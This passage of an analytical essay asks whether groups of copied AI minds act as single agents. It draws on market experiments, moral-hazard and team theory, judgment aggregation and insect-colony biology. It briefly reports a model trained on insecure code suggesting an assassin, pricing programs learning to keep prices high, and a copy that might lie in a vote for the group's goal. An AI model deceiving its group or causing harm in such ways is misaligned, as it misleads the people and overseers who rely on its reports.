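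An example in Tubaro (2009), *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, shows why the rules of the auction matter as well as the no-loss rule. Five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down, nobody loses, but each trade gains only 1, for a total of 5. The best arrangement has three trades, of 10 with 1, 8 with 3 and 6 with 5, for a total gain of 15. The double auction tends towards this arrangement because only the highest bid and the lowest offer count at any moment, and even a buyer who bids at random tends to bid more if she can go up to 10 than if she has to stop at 4.

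Gode and Sunder concluded that market discipline produced the efficiency, and that traders' motives and intelligence had little to do with it. They treated the no-loss rule as part of that discipline, a kind of budget limit. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the rule instead gives every trader a basic form of rationality, the refusal of deals that would leave it worse off. A buyer who values a load of wheat at $500 may come to the market with $800. The organisers can stop her from bidding more than $800, but they don't know what the wheat is worth to her, so only her own judgment keeps her from bidding $700.

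They also deny that prices settled with the random traders. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was about 8.5 with random traders and 1.7 with humans. A program that learned in a simple way from earlier bids and offers matched the humans.

Tubaro agrees about the budget limit but places the random traders between no intelligence and full rationality, since they avoid losses but don't try to maximize their gains. She also finds a second form of rationality hidden in the design. Traders buying several units had to buy the most valuable one first, so the experimenters had in effect ranked the traders' needs for them.

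Other criticism concerns the auction's rules. Each trade cancelled all standing bids and offers, and everyone then drew new prices. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the 1993 results and found that they depended heavily on a previously unnoticed assumption about the market's rules. When *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* dropped the redrawing of prices, refusing losses was no longer enough for an efficient outcome, and traders' ability to learn became very valuable. Later work by Sunder and Antoni Bosch-Domènech, which Ladley reviews, found that efficiency also falls when random traders take part in several connected markets.

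In a simple market with suitable rules, traders who know only what a good is worth to them can achieve nearly all the possible gains from trade, even without greed or foresight. But they need some standard for judging one deal worse than another, so they must respond at least minimally to incentives.

### Why firms may fit better than people

If constraints explain so much of behavior, economic models should predict best where constraints are tight, as the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued in 1994. They noted that economists have had more success with the theory of the firm than with the theory of the consumer, and that rational choice models fit political parties better than voters. They attributed this to competition, which leaves firms and parties few ways to survive.

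Suppose a bakery takes in $100 a day and spends $95, including $60 on flour. If it overpays for flour by 10%, it loses a dollar a day and will eventually close. An economist who knows nothing about bakers can therefore predict that the bakeries still open in ten years will be careful about flour. But a shopper who overpays for bread by 10% has slightly less money for other things and stays in the market. Similarly, a party that ignores what most voters want will lose office, whereas a voter who chooses a candidate for her smile loses almost nothing, since one vote rarely decides the result.

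Ross's *The Economic Agent* (2012) supports this reading with some history. In the 1870s, William Stanley Jevons still thought of the agent as a human being who bought things for the sensations they gave him. Once economists had replaced pleasure with preference rankings, Samuelson could start from total market demand and hardly mention agents. Ross argues that the agent in modern theory is only a reference point to which the economist attaches a set of consistent preferences. If it gives up y to get x, it must not also give up x to get y. This doesn't require one agent for each human body. Ross thinks that critics who complain that economic agents are unlike people have misunderstood what the concept is for, and notes that nobody tells physicists to model rocks and tables instead of fields.

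This fits Hanson's defence of simple models, but it makes them depend on competition. The economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that firms survive by making some profit, not necessarily the largest possible. A bakery with no competitor for fifty miles could overpay for flour for decades. Similarly, a group of copied minds that bids against others for hardware would be easier to predict than a singleton, which has no rivals and whose behaviour would therefore depend much more on what it wanted.

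### When a group of rational members is not a rational agent

People who each choose consistently can choose inconsistently as a group, when shopping as well as in majority voting. Suppose Ann and Ben have $10 each, apples cost $2 and pears cost $1. Ann buys 5 apples, and Ben buys 3 apples and 4 pears. Then the prices swap, and Ann buys 4 apples and 3 pears while Ben buys 5 pears. Each is consistent because Ann prefers her second basket but couldn't afford it at the old prices, where it cost $11, and Ben prefers his first but couldn't afford it at the new prices, where it also cost $11. Together, they first buy 8 apples and 4 pears, then 4 apples and 8 pears. This is inconsistent because each time they choose one combination when they could have bought the other for $16 of their $20.

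As a couple, though, they bought 8 apples and 4 pears at the old prices and 4 apples and 8 pears at the new ones. They had $20 to spend, and at either set of prices the other basket would have cost $16. So the couple chose each basket when it could have afforded the other. A single shopper who did that would be contradicting herself. The couple also bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive, which a crowd of Becker's random shoppers would not do.

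In the early 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that individual rationality places few restrictions on a market's excess demand, z(p), which is the amount of each good that people want at prices p minus the amount that exists. If everyone is rational, z(p) changes smoothly with prices, stays the same when all prices double, and satisfies p·z(p) = 0, because people can spend only what they earn by selling what they own. Conversely, any function with these three properties is exactly the excess demand of some population of perfectly rational consumers, as long as there are at least as many consumers as goods and no price is close to zero. A market of rational people can therefore have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, or fail to settle at any of them.

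Tubaro notes that this, combined with the work on random traders, means individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for order in the market as a whole.

The theorem also matters for groups of copies. Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that excess demand can be just as arbitrary when all consumers have the same preferences and differ only in how much they own. A thousand copies that each want hours for themselves could therefore behave as a group in ways that no single copy would. The problem does not arise if the copies share a goal and pool their hours, because the group then has one ranking of outcomes and one budget.

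### Learned goals and manufactured workers

Models of consistent choice also require an agent to have goals that an economist can identify. *An Economy of AI Agents*, by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, starts by noting that engineers build AI systems to optimise, which would seem to make them ideal economic agents. Several experiments have found that language models choose much as textbook agents do, but other researchers have questioned whether the models' preferences are stable. Some of the models the chapter covers scored poorly on economic reasoning in 2024, but later models are far more capable.

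Greater ability does not make an agent's goals less opaque. A designer cannot write a reward that covers every situation, just as an employer cannot write a contract that does. Researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and it later suggested that a user who had trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. An economist who assumed that the model's only goals were those its trainers had rewarded would have predicted its behaviour badly.

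Hadfield and Koh also explain when such gaps would matter for markets. Suppose AI agents shop for people and sometimes misjudge what their owners want. If there are many agents and their mistakes are independent and average out to zero, prices will still reflect what people want. Becker's result relied on the same kind of averaging. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, and a thousand agents that all overvalue onions will push up the price of onions.

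The way an agent learns can also produce results that look strategic. In simulations, separate pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level. One explanation, reported by Hadfield and Koh, is that the programs stop experimenting too early to discover that undercutting their rivals would be profitable. An economist who knew only the programs' incentives would miss this.

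Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that economists have one set of intuitions for labour and another for capital, and that neither would hold for an AI able to do any job a person can do. When a country's population grows, wages need not collapse, because the newcomers also buy things and find new work to do. When demand for a machine grows, manufacturers build more of them and learn to build them more cheaply. AI workers could find new work, as immigrants do, and could also be mass-produced.

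Suppose an AI worker produces $100 of output a day and costs $20 a day to build and run. Economists who treat it as labour will expect its earnings to stay high, while those who treat it as capital will expect them to fall towards $20. As long as such workers earn more than they cost, it is profitable to build more of them, as in Shulman's market for emulations, and some of them can build the hardware for the next ones. Growth could then be far faster than in an economy that has to wait twenty years for a new worker. Byrnes relies on supply and demand throughout, so he disputes only the assumption that nobody can manufacture workers.

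Byrnes argued that AIs could be customers in such an economy, in reply to the objection that they have no use for films or restaurant meals. He pointed out that someone who spends a fortune on rockets instead of films is still a customer. An AI that wanted to cure cancer, for example, would have to buy laboratories.

### What this means for the three claims

Very little theory is needed to show that scarcity still applies to groups. If a group has a goal that more of some resource would serve, and the resource is limited, then the resource has a shadow price. This is true however many minds the group contains and whether or not they are selfish.

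The effect of incentives on the group is more conditional. An offer of extra hours will change the group's behavior predictably if the group chooses consistently, which Ann and Ben did not do as a couple, and if outsiders know roughly what it wants. Strong competition can partly compensate when either condition fails, because groups that ignore what their surroundings reward tend to disappear.

We can't learn from these models whether incentives remain within a group. Becker's shoppers and the random traders never form one, and the planner example assumes that both managers follow instructions. Suppose the planner asks each manager what its project is worth, and the glossary manager reports 40√y when the true value is 20√y. The planner will then give the glossary 94 hours instead of 80. The glossary's true value rises from 179 to 194, but the total falls from 224 to 218. The lie therefore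 benefits a manager who cares only about the glossary, but not one who cares about the whole edition. Hours are equally scarce with either kind of manager, and their true shadow price is still 1.12.

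## Theory: what a shared goal solves and what it leaves unsolved

Overstating the value of one's own project, as the glossary manager did, is common in real companies. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes his first job, at a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. The company had hired him to run a planning model with thousands of variables to help headquarters decide where to invest. Factory staff wanted to know what numbers to give him to get enough money for their own plans. After some months he suggested giving up on the model, partly because he worried about this gaming. But he had also concluded that good data would be very hard to get even if everyone at the factories meant well. The quality of the figures varied a lot, and people often disagreed about them, especially where one factory depended on another.

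If everyone in the company had shared a goal, nobody would have gamed the model, but many of the figures would still have been poor. Economists use the theory of moral hazard to study the first problem, which arises when members want different things, and team theory to study the second, which arises because members know different things.

### Ten members and a tenth of the output

Moral hazard occurs when a member of a group puts in too little effort because they bear the whole burden of it but get only part of the benefit, and nobody can fully observe how hard they work. In a well-known example from 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. The weight they load in a day shows their combined output, but not how much each man contributed.

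Suppose a group has ten members, its output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs a member e²/2. If everyone works at e = 1, output is 10 and the total cost is 5, which leaves a surplus of 5. The group can't do better, because effort beyond that point costs more than it produces.

If the members split the output equally, a member who works a little harder bears the whole extra cost but receives only a tenth of the extra output, so each member stops at e = 0.1. Output falls to 1, the total cost to 0.05 and the surplus to 0.95. Each member's net gain is 0.095 instead of 0.5. They would all prefer that everyone work at full effort, but a member who did so alone would bear a cost of 0.5 and receive only 0.19, a tenth of the total output of 1.9.

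Adding members does not raise total output. With n members, each works at 1/n, so the total is always 1.

Members return to full effort if they all value the whole output instead of just their own shares. An extra unit of effort is then worth 1 to the member who makes it, so each chooses e = 1 and the surplus is again 5. This holds even if each member counts only its own cost of effort. Such members do not quite have a shared goal, since each would rather a colleague bore that cost. Members with a strictly shared goal would each maximise total output minus everyone's costs, and would also choose e = 1.

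Members who care only partly about each other can recover much of the loss. If each member gives its colleagues' gains a weight of w, compared with 1 for its own, one more unit of output is worth 0.1 + 0.9w to it, and it works at that level. With w = 0.5, effort is 0.55 and the surplus is 3.99, so the group recovers three quarters of what it lost to shirking. Larger groups recover the same fraction. This is relevant to the disagreement between Hanson and Shulman about keeping copies' values aligned, because copies that have become somewhat less devoted to one another might still shirk very little. But the calculation covers only copies that care less about the common output. If their values drift so far that they want a different output, working harder could make things worse.

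### Holmström's theorem

The ten members could look for a better way to divide the output. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that under fairly general conditions there isn't one. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the proof, states the conditions in full:

- The team has at least two members, and pay can depend only on total output.
- Each extra unit of a member's effort raises output, by no more than the last unit did, and costs the member at least as much as the last.
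- A member's payoff is its pay minus the cost of its own effort.
- The best plan requires some effort from everyone and leaves a positive surplus.
- The members' shares always add up to exactly the output. Economists call this budget balance.

Under these conditions, no sharing rule makes the best efforts an equilibrium, because at least one member can always gain by changing only its own effort.

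To see why, suppose the ten members produce 9.99 instead of 10. Any one of them could have caused this by working 0.01 less, which would have saved it 0.00995 in effort. Since nobody knows who did it, the rule must deter all ten by cutting each member's pay by at least that amount, for a total of at least 0.0995. But output fell by only 0.01, so if the shares add up to the output, at least one member's pay falls by too little to deter it. Border notes that this argument also covers rules under which pay jumps suddenly, while a shorter proof with calculus covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output.

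The theorem does not apply if the team is willing to give up some of the output. The team could pay each member 0.9 if output reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. A member who slacks saves at most 0.5 and loses 0.9, so everyone works at full effort as long as they expect the others to do so. If they expect the others to do nothing, they will do nothing too, because reaching the target alone would take an effort of 10, at a cost of 50.

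If the team just misses, its members would want to share the 9.99 units after all, and if they expect to do this, the threat no longer works. So somebody outside the team has to take the output away. Holmström saw this as a reason firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers might do better than partnerships. Alchian and Demsetz had instead explained the owner's role as watching the workers, with the leftover profit as the reward for doing it well. Holmström's owner need not watch anyone, but it keeps 1 unit when the team succeeds and 9.99 when the team just fails, so it could profit by bribing one member to slack.

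Other remedies drop one of the remaining conditions. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) lists repeated play alongside the outside owner as a standard solution. Members who expect to work together again can promise each other bonuses for effort and keep these promises to preserve future cooperation. In *How to share it out* (2017), pay depends on a ranking of the members' efforts, for example through a contest. A member who slacks is likely to fall in the ranking and lose pay to its colleagues, so full effort is possible even though the team distributes everything it produces.

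A ranking helps because it contains information about individuals that total output lacks. Holmström and Steven Shavell showed in 1979 that an extra measure of performance improves a contract if and only if it adds information about what the worker did. But Holmström warns in his lecture that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or encourage them to collude.

Attitudes to risk also matter. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, analysed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when output is low. Suppose a team of ten then gives everything it produced to one member picked at random. Members who dislike risk would much rather have a certain tenth than a one-in-ten chance of the whole, so the threat can keep them all working without wasting any output. Members who care only about average pay would see little difference between the two.

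Each of these schemes needs an outsider, a long relationship, measurements of each member, or risk-averse members. A shared goal needs none of these, because members who share one no longer care only about their own pay and effort. Factories that pay people by team output provide one test of how much members shirk without a shared goal, and *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports another on AI agents.

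A shared goal also makes it safer to use prices inside a group. At the conglomerate, Holmström proposed charging factories a price for borrowed money that was set partly by an internal market. He now considers the proposal a failure and most attempts to bring the market inside the firm misguided, because strong financial incentives can make people neglect or fake whatever the firm cannot measure. At Wells Fargo, bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. If the managers of the index and the glossary both wanted the best edition, they would treat the price of machine hours only as information about the other project's needs.

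### The same goal with different information

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's 1972 book on teams deals with groups that have no incentive problem. Radner places their theory between the study of individual decisions under uncertainty and game theory. Team members still have to settle who decides what, who learns what, and how each should act on what it knows.

Groves and Radner (1972) studied a team of factory managers and a resource manager who all want the highest expected output. The factories need scarce resources, and each manager observes things the others do not, such as how productive a factory is or how much of a resource has arrived. Groves and Radner worked out how the managers should decide under several arrangements for exchanging messages about prices and demands.

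A smaller problem shows how much a team can lose when its members lack information. Two translator copies, A and B, both want a torn page repaired. The repair is worth 1 and needs only one of them, so if both do it, one copy's work is wasted. Each copy's cost of doing the repair depends on what it is doing at the time. That cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each copy knows only its own. Both want to maximize the value of the repair minus the total cost.

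If they can't communicate, the best each can do is to repair the page when its own cost is below some limit. Call A's limit s and B's limit t. At least one of them does the repair with probability s + t − st, and the expected costs are s²/2 and t²/2, so the expected value is

s + t − st − s²/2 − t²/2 = (s + t) − (s + t)²/2.

This is highest when s + t = 1, where it equals 1/2. For example, both copies could use a limit of 1/2. The page then stays torn a quarter of the time, and both copies repair it another quarter of the time. They would do equally well on average if A always did the repair, whatever its cost.

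If both copies knew both costs, the copy with the lower cost would always do the repair. The lower cost averages 1/3, so the value would be 2/3. Knowing both costs is therefore worth up to 1/6 to the copies, and without that knowledge they lose a quarter of the value they could have had, even though they want all the same things. This confirms Hanson's claim that agents with the same values can coordinate badly, at least when they know different things.

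A single yes-or-no message recovers most of the loss. Suppose A does the repair and says so if its cost is below 1/2, and otherwise tells B to do it. Half the time A does it, at an average cost of 1/4, and half the time B does it, at an average cost of 1/2. The expected value is 5/8, so the message is worth 1/8, three quarters of what full information would be worth. But if sending it took machine time worth 0.15, the copies should stay silent, even though the page would then sometimes remain torn.

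A shared goal matters here because it makes the message believable. If A wanted the page repaired but cared only about its own costs, it would always tell B to do it. B would learn nothing, and the expected value would drop back to 1/2. Without messages, a shared goal adds nothing in this example, because copies that care only about their own costs could behave the same way. Such a copy would also use a limit of 1/2 if it expected the other to do so, because at that limit its cost equals the chance that the page would otherwise stay torn.

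Being identical can even be a disadvantage. Suppose both copies know that each copy that does the repair subtracts 0.4 from the total value. If they reason in exactly the same way and have no names or numbers to tell them apart, they will either both do it, for a value of 0.2, or both leave it. Their best option is to act at random, each doing the repair with probability 0.6, which yields 0.36 on average. If they had numbers, a rule that the lower-numbered copy does the repair would yield 0.6. The thousand translators would therefore need something like job titles to coordinate their work, even though none of them would care about status.

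### What messages and planning cost

Thomas Marschak's survey *Organization Structure* (2006) separates organisations whose members need inducements from "incentive-free" ones, whose members reliably follow whatever rules a designer gives them and "may be thought of as robots". The designer of an incentive-free organisation still has to weigh good decisions against the resources used to learn about the world and pass on what members have learned. If all members sent everything they learned to a central office, much of that information would be useless.

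One of the procedures he describes needs only yes-or-no answers. A central agent announces a proposal, and each member checks it against its own private information. The central agent keeps announcing proposals until everyone answers yes. For the torn page, the proposal might be "A does it, and 0.4 lies between your costs". A answers yes if its cost is below 0.4, and B if its cost is above. Once both have said yes, the copy with the lower cost does the repair, and neither has had to report its exact cost. But the central agent may have to try many proposals first, so members may have to give many answers, even though each one is short.

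Thomas Marschak also mentions an old claim that prices are the most economical way to allocate resources efficiently, because they transmit exactly the information needed. That may be true of some problems, but prices did not help with the glossary that was of little use until nearly complete. It is also unclear how cheaper computing affects the best structure for an organisation. An old conjecture was that it would move decisions to the top, and a newer one is that it will give local managers more authority.

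Finding the best rules is itself a problem. Suppose each of ten members observes one of ten possible facts and then chooses between two actions. Each member has 2¹⁰ possible rules, so the team has 2¹⁰⁰ joint plans, or about 10³⁰. A planner can't rely on improving one member's rule at a time, because a plan may be poor even when no single change would improve it. For example, if every copy files its pages under an old system, the first to switch makes its pages harder to find, even though all the copies would benefit from switching together.

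Some team problems have simple solutions. Radner proved that if all the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the losses are quadratic, the best rules are linear, so each member can multiply what it observes by fixed numbers and add up the results. But John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans showed that the general problem is NP-hard, as *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts, so a fast method for solving it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. In 2002 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues found that planning can be intractable even for a team that acts over a limited number of steps. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well AI agents pool information, cites this result.

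These results concern exact solutions to the hardest cases. A team can often find a good plan without finding the best one, as people do when they assign each task to one person. Still, planning time is scarce, because the translators would have to take it from the same 10,000 hours as everything else.

### When members with one goal reach different conclusions

Team theory assumes a single objective and common initial beliefs. Real groups often have to form a common view from members' separate judgments, and this can go wrong even if every member is consistent and all share the same goal.

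Suppose three copies must decide whether to translate a bundle of letters. They agree that it is worth the hours if and only if the letters are genuine and nobody has published them before. Each copy has looked at different evidence, and they vote on all three questions:

| | Are they genuine? | Are they unpublished? | Should we translate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 18 | Yes | No | No |
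| Copy 19 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group now holds that the letters are genuine and unpublished and that genuine, unpublished letters are worth translating, but also that these letters are not worth translating. Legal scholars had already noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who call it the discursive dilemma, proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically connected like these, no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all members alike and all questions alike, and always produce complete and consistent group judgments.

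One solution is to vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion from the results, in which case the group translates the letters. This treats some questions differently from others, and it can override the members' own conclusions. Suppose the letters must also be legible, and each copy rejects a different one of the three conditions. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the group translates a bundle that all three copies consider worthless. Alternatively, the copies could vote only on whether to translate. This would respect the majority's conclusion but leave the copies with no agreed reasons to apply to the next bundle.

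Which procedure makes better decisions depends on which mistakes do more harm. Suppose there are two premises and each copy independently has a 70% chance of being right about each. If a bundle is worth translating, voting on the premises accepts it 61% of the time and voting on the conclusion accepts it 49% of the time. But if only one premise is true, voting on the premises wrongly accepts the bundle 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the conclusion. A group might therefore prefer to vote on the premises when it has hours to spare, but not when it is short of time.

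Even a copy with no selfish motives might be tempted to vote dishonestly. Copy 18 believes that the letters have already been published and that translating them would waste the group's time. If it falsely votes that they are forgeries, the group rejects the premise that they are genuine and drops the bundle. Copy 18 would do this for the sake of the shared goal, because it trusts its own evidence more than its colleagues'. If the copies showed each other all their evidence and weighed it in the same way, they would probably agree, and any voting rule would work. So the dilemma matters to a group with a shared goal mainly when exchanging evidence takes a lot of time or other resources.

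### Arrow's theorem and members with different goals

A related problem is how to combine the preferences of members who want different things. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible combination of members' rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too; the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two; and no single member's preferences can always prevail. The circular majorities that can arise when three people rank three options are an example of this problem.

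If all members have the same ranking, the group can adopt it, so Arrow's theorem is no obstacle for a group with a shared goal. Other groups can avoid the problem in several ways. One works when the options lie along a line. Suppose three copies want to spend 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 hours on checking, and each likes an option less the further it is from its own choice. A majority then prefers 4,000 to any other number, and the majority's preferences cannot form a circle. Groups can also use numerical scores, which contain more information than rankings. Dai's merged AI does this by taking a weighted average of scores, but each of the original AIs would then have a reason to exaggerate its own.

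### Treating a group as one agent

Some philosophers think a group can be an agent without a shared goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) briefly summarises List and Pettit's 2011 account, in which a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process them. The account does not require members to share beliefs or desires.

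Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test that looks only at behaviour. A group counts as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does. To make this precise, they compare two causal models. The detailed model, M, contains every member, and the simple model, M*, has one decision-maker in place of the group. One mapping, τ, translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and another, ω, does the same for interventions, such as a tax on some of the members. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

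P(τ(V)) in M after y = P(V*) in M* after ω(y),

where V and V* stand for the variables in each model. In other words, changing something in the real group and then summarising the result must lead to the same predictions as making the corresponding change in the summary. Predicting what the group does when nobody interferes is not enough.

The simple decision-maker must also respond rationally to its circumstances. Any object that is indifferent to everything meets this requirement, so Jørgensen and colleagues call agency non-trivial only if behaviour changes with the circumstances. They prove that, under some technical conditions, members who act the same way whatever happens around them cannot form a non-trivial agent.

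Their main example is a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the action that the critic scores highest, and training adjusts the critic only to make its scores match the rewards that follow. Neither part seeks reward. But suppose one action yields a reward of 3 and another yields 5. An accurate critic scores them 3 and 5, so the actor picks the second. If the second action's reward drops to 1, the critic lowers its score and the actor switches to the first. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair qualifies as a single agent that maximises reward. The pair also has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings to get reward, which an analysis of each part alone would miss.

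They then measured how well the idea fits countries that vote. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens live in five countries, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total. Interventions such as taxes or advocacy reduce how much particular citizens want to pollute. For each voting rule, the researchers modelled every country as one agent with preferences of the same mathematical form as a citizen's, and trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens into changes in that agent. They compared the model's predictions with a baseline that assumed the interventions had no effect:

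| | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule | Median rule | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Average error of the one-agent model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Reduction in error | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, the country picks the level with the highest total value, and each citizen pays for any loss that her report imposes on the others. This makes it in her own interest to report honestly. The good fit under this rule is unsurprising, because the sum of the citizens' preferences has exactly the form that the researchers assumed for a country. The fit is slightly worse under the median rule, perhaps because an intervention can change which citizen is in the middle.

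The random dictator's score is harder to interpret. This rule adopts the choice of one citizen drawn by lot, so the results vary widely and even the baseline has a large error. Yet once the lot is drawn, the country pursues one person's goals. A low score can therefore mean that a group has no stable goal or that its goal changes at random, and an outsider might want to treat these cases differently. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and also show that whether a group counts as one agent can depend on the definition of rationality. The definition may matter for copies, which could take into account that the others reason the same way.

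Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the country in this simulation acts as one agent because payments give selfish citizens a reason to be honest, though the citizens never come to share a goal. A group can thus look unified from outside even when its unity depends largely on incentives within it.

A team can also look unified while its members shirk. Suppose each unit of output from the ten members who share equally is worth p instead of 1. Each member works at p/10, so total output is p. A single agent would choose the same output if producing X units cost it X²/2. But ten members can produce X units for a total of only X²/20 by dividing the work equally. The team therefore responds to every change in price exactly as one agent would if effort were ten times as costly as it really is. Someone who saw only the team's total output would conclude that its members had a strong dislike of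 work, when in fact their dislike of work is unchanged and each collects only a tenth of what they produce.

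## Evidence from biology: cells, bodies and insect colonies

A honeybee colony looks even more unified than that team. Almost none of its workers reproduce, and they spend their lives raising the queen's offspring. Shulman compared his groups of copied minds to colonies like this. Biologists can investigate whether the workers cooperate because their interests coincide or because something stops them from doing otherwise. They can remove the queen, test how closely the workers are related and record which of them lay eggs.

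### How separate units came to reproduce as one

The ancestors of the cells in a human body lived alone and divided whenever they could. A liver cell can still divide, but its genes outlast the body only if the body has children. Biologists call it a major evolutionary transition when units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as part of a larger whole. *Economic drivers of biological complexity* (Phelps and Russell, 2015) describes a series of these transitions, each of which added a level of organisation: molecules combined into DNA, cells into bodies and some animals into societies.

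Biologists call these transitions fraternal when they united relatives, such as the cells of a body, and egalitarian when they united unrelated partners, such as host cells and the bacteria they took in, which became the energy-producing parts of complex cells. A thousand copies of one mind would resemble a fraternal group, while Dai's merger of AIs with different goals would be closer to an egalitarian one.

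Both kinds of group face the same problem as the ten members who shared their output equally. A member that benefits from cooperation without contributing can leave more descendants than one that contributes, so natural selection among the members should tend to break the group up. Phelps and Russell add that one must also explain where the benefits come from. Their main answer is division of labour, and they point out that larger benefits reduce the advantage of cheating relative to cooperating.

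### Hamilton's rule

In the 1960s the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours an animal that helps others reproduce at a cost to its own reproduction. Relatives share many genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help can spread through the relatives it helps. Hamilton's condition is

rB > C,

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is their relatedness. Suppose an animal can either raise one offspring of its own or help a relative raise three more. Full siblings usually have a relatedness of 0.5, so helping one is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and selection favours it. Half-siblings have a relatedness of 0.25, which makes the help worth only 0.75. Identical twins have a relatedness of 1, so selection favours any help that produces more offspring than it costs.

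Relatedness thus plays the same role as the weight w in the ten-member example, which measured how much each member cared about its colleagues' gains. The animals need not care about anything, though, because selection over many generations favors behavior that gives relatives' gains this weight.

Ants, bees and wasps have unusual family relationships because males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of genes. Two sisters with the same father get identical genes from him and share half of those from their mother, which gives them a relatedness of 0.75. But a honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so most of her daughters are half-sisters and their average relatedness is only 0.3.

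Workers in many of these species can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, give a formula for how many workers should do so if nothing stops them. Suppose L workers lay eggs and do no other work, while N workers do all the work. In a large colony where most males are workers' sons, one more worker gains by switching to laying as long as

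(1 − R)/L > 2R/N,

where R is the average relatedness among workers. The left side is the gain from replacing some of the colony's other males with her own sons. The right side is the loss from having one worker fewer, since the colony then raises fewer young queens and males. The two sides are equal when the share of workers laying eggs is

L/(L + N) = (1 − R)/(1 + R).

In a colony of 1,000 honeybees where relatedness between workers (R) is 0.3 and 100 workers lay eggs, the gain from switching to laying is 0.007 and the loss is about 0.0007. More workers should therefore switch, until about 540 (54%) are laying. The predicted share of laying workers is 33% when the queen has mated with two males and 14% when she has mated with one. It is zero only when workers are genetically identical (R = 1).

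### Workers that destroy each other's eggs

Fewer than one honeybee worker in a thousand lays eggs while the colony has a queen. One reason is that workers kill each other's eggs, which biologists call worker policing. In some species the queen also kills workers' eggs.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested whether policing explains the workers' restraint by comparing the honeybee with nine species of wasp, all with one queen per colony. They measured the effectiveness of policing by how much worse workers' eggs survive than the queen's. For example, if 2% of workers' eggs and 80% of the queen's survive a trial, policing is 1 − 2/80, or 97.5%, effective. For some species they instead compared the share of workers' sons among male eggs with the share among older males. They dissected workers and counted a worker as reproductive if her largest developing egg was at least half the size of a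 mature egg.

Their data for five of the ten species show how much colonies differ:

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Reproductive workers, with queen | Reproductive workers, without queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
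| *Polistes chinensis*, a paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers reproduced where policing was more effective, with a correlation of −0.94. In colonies with a queen, Wenseleers and Ratnieks found that a larger share of workers reproduced where workers were more closely related, with a correlation of +0.82. This is the opposite of what we would expect if workers held back only for the sake of their relatives. Both results held after they accounted for some species sharing recent ancestry and so not being independent evidence.

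When a colony loses its queen, policing stops and the workers raise a last batch of males before the colony dies. In these colonies, workers reproduced less when they were more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts, with a correlation of −0.79. Policing hides this effect in colonies with a queen because policing tends to be most effective where relatedness is low.

Ten species is a small sample, and losing a queen changes more than policing. A colony without a queen can't raise new ones, so its workers have less reason to keep the nest running. The table also has exceptions, since the share of workers that reproduced hardly changed without a queen in Norwegian wasps and fell in the paper wasps. The honeybee is the strongest case, with the share rising from less than 0.1% of workers to more than a third.

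Larval feeding gives separate evidence. A calculation similar to the one for egg-laying predicts that about 56% of female honeybee larvae would develop into queens if they could choose. Only about 0.01% do, because adult workers control the food and give most larvae too little to become queens. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, future queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells, so the adults can't control them in this way. The predicted share is 20%, and up to 20% of females do become queens. The colony needs only one or two queens a year, so the workers kill the rest.

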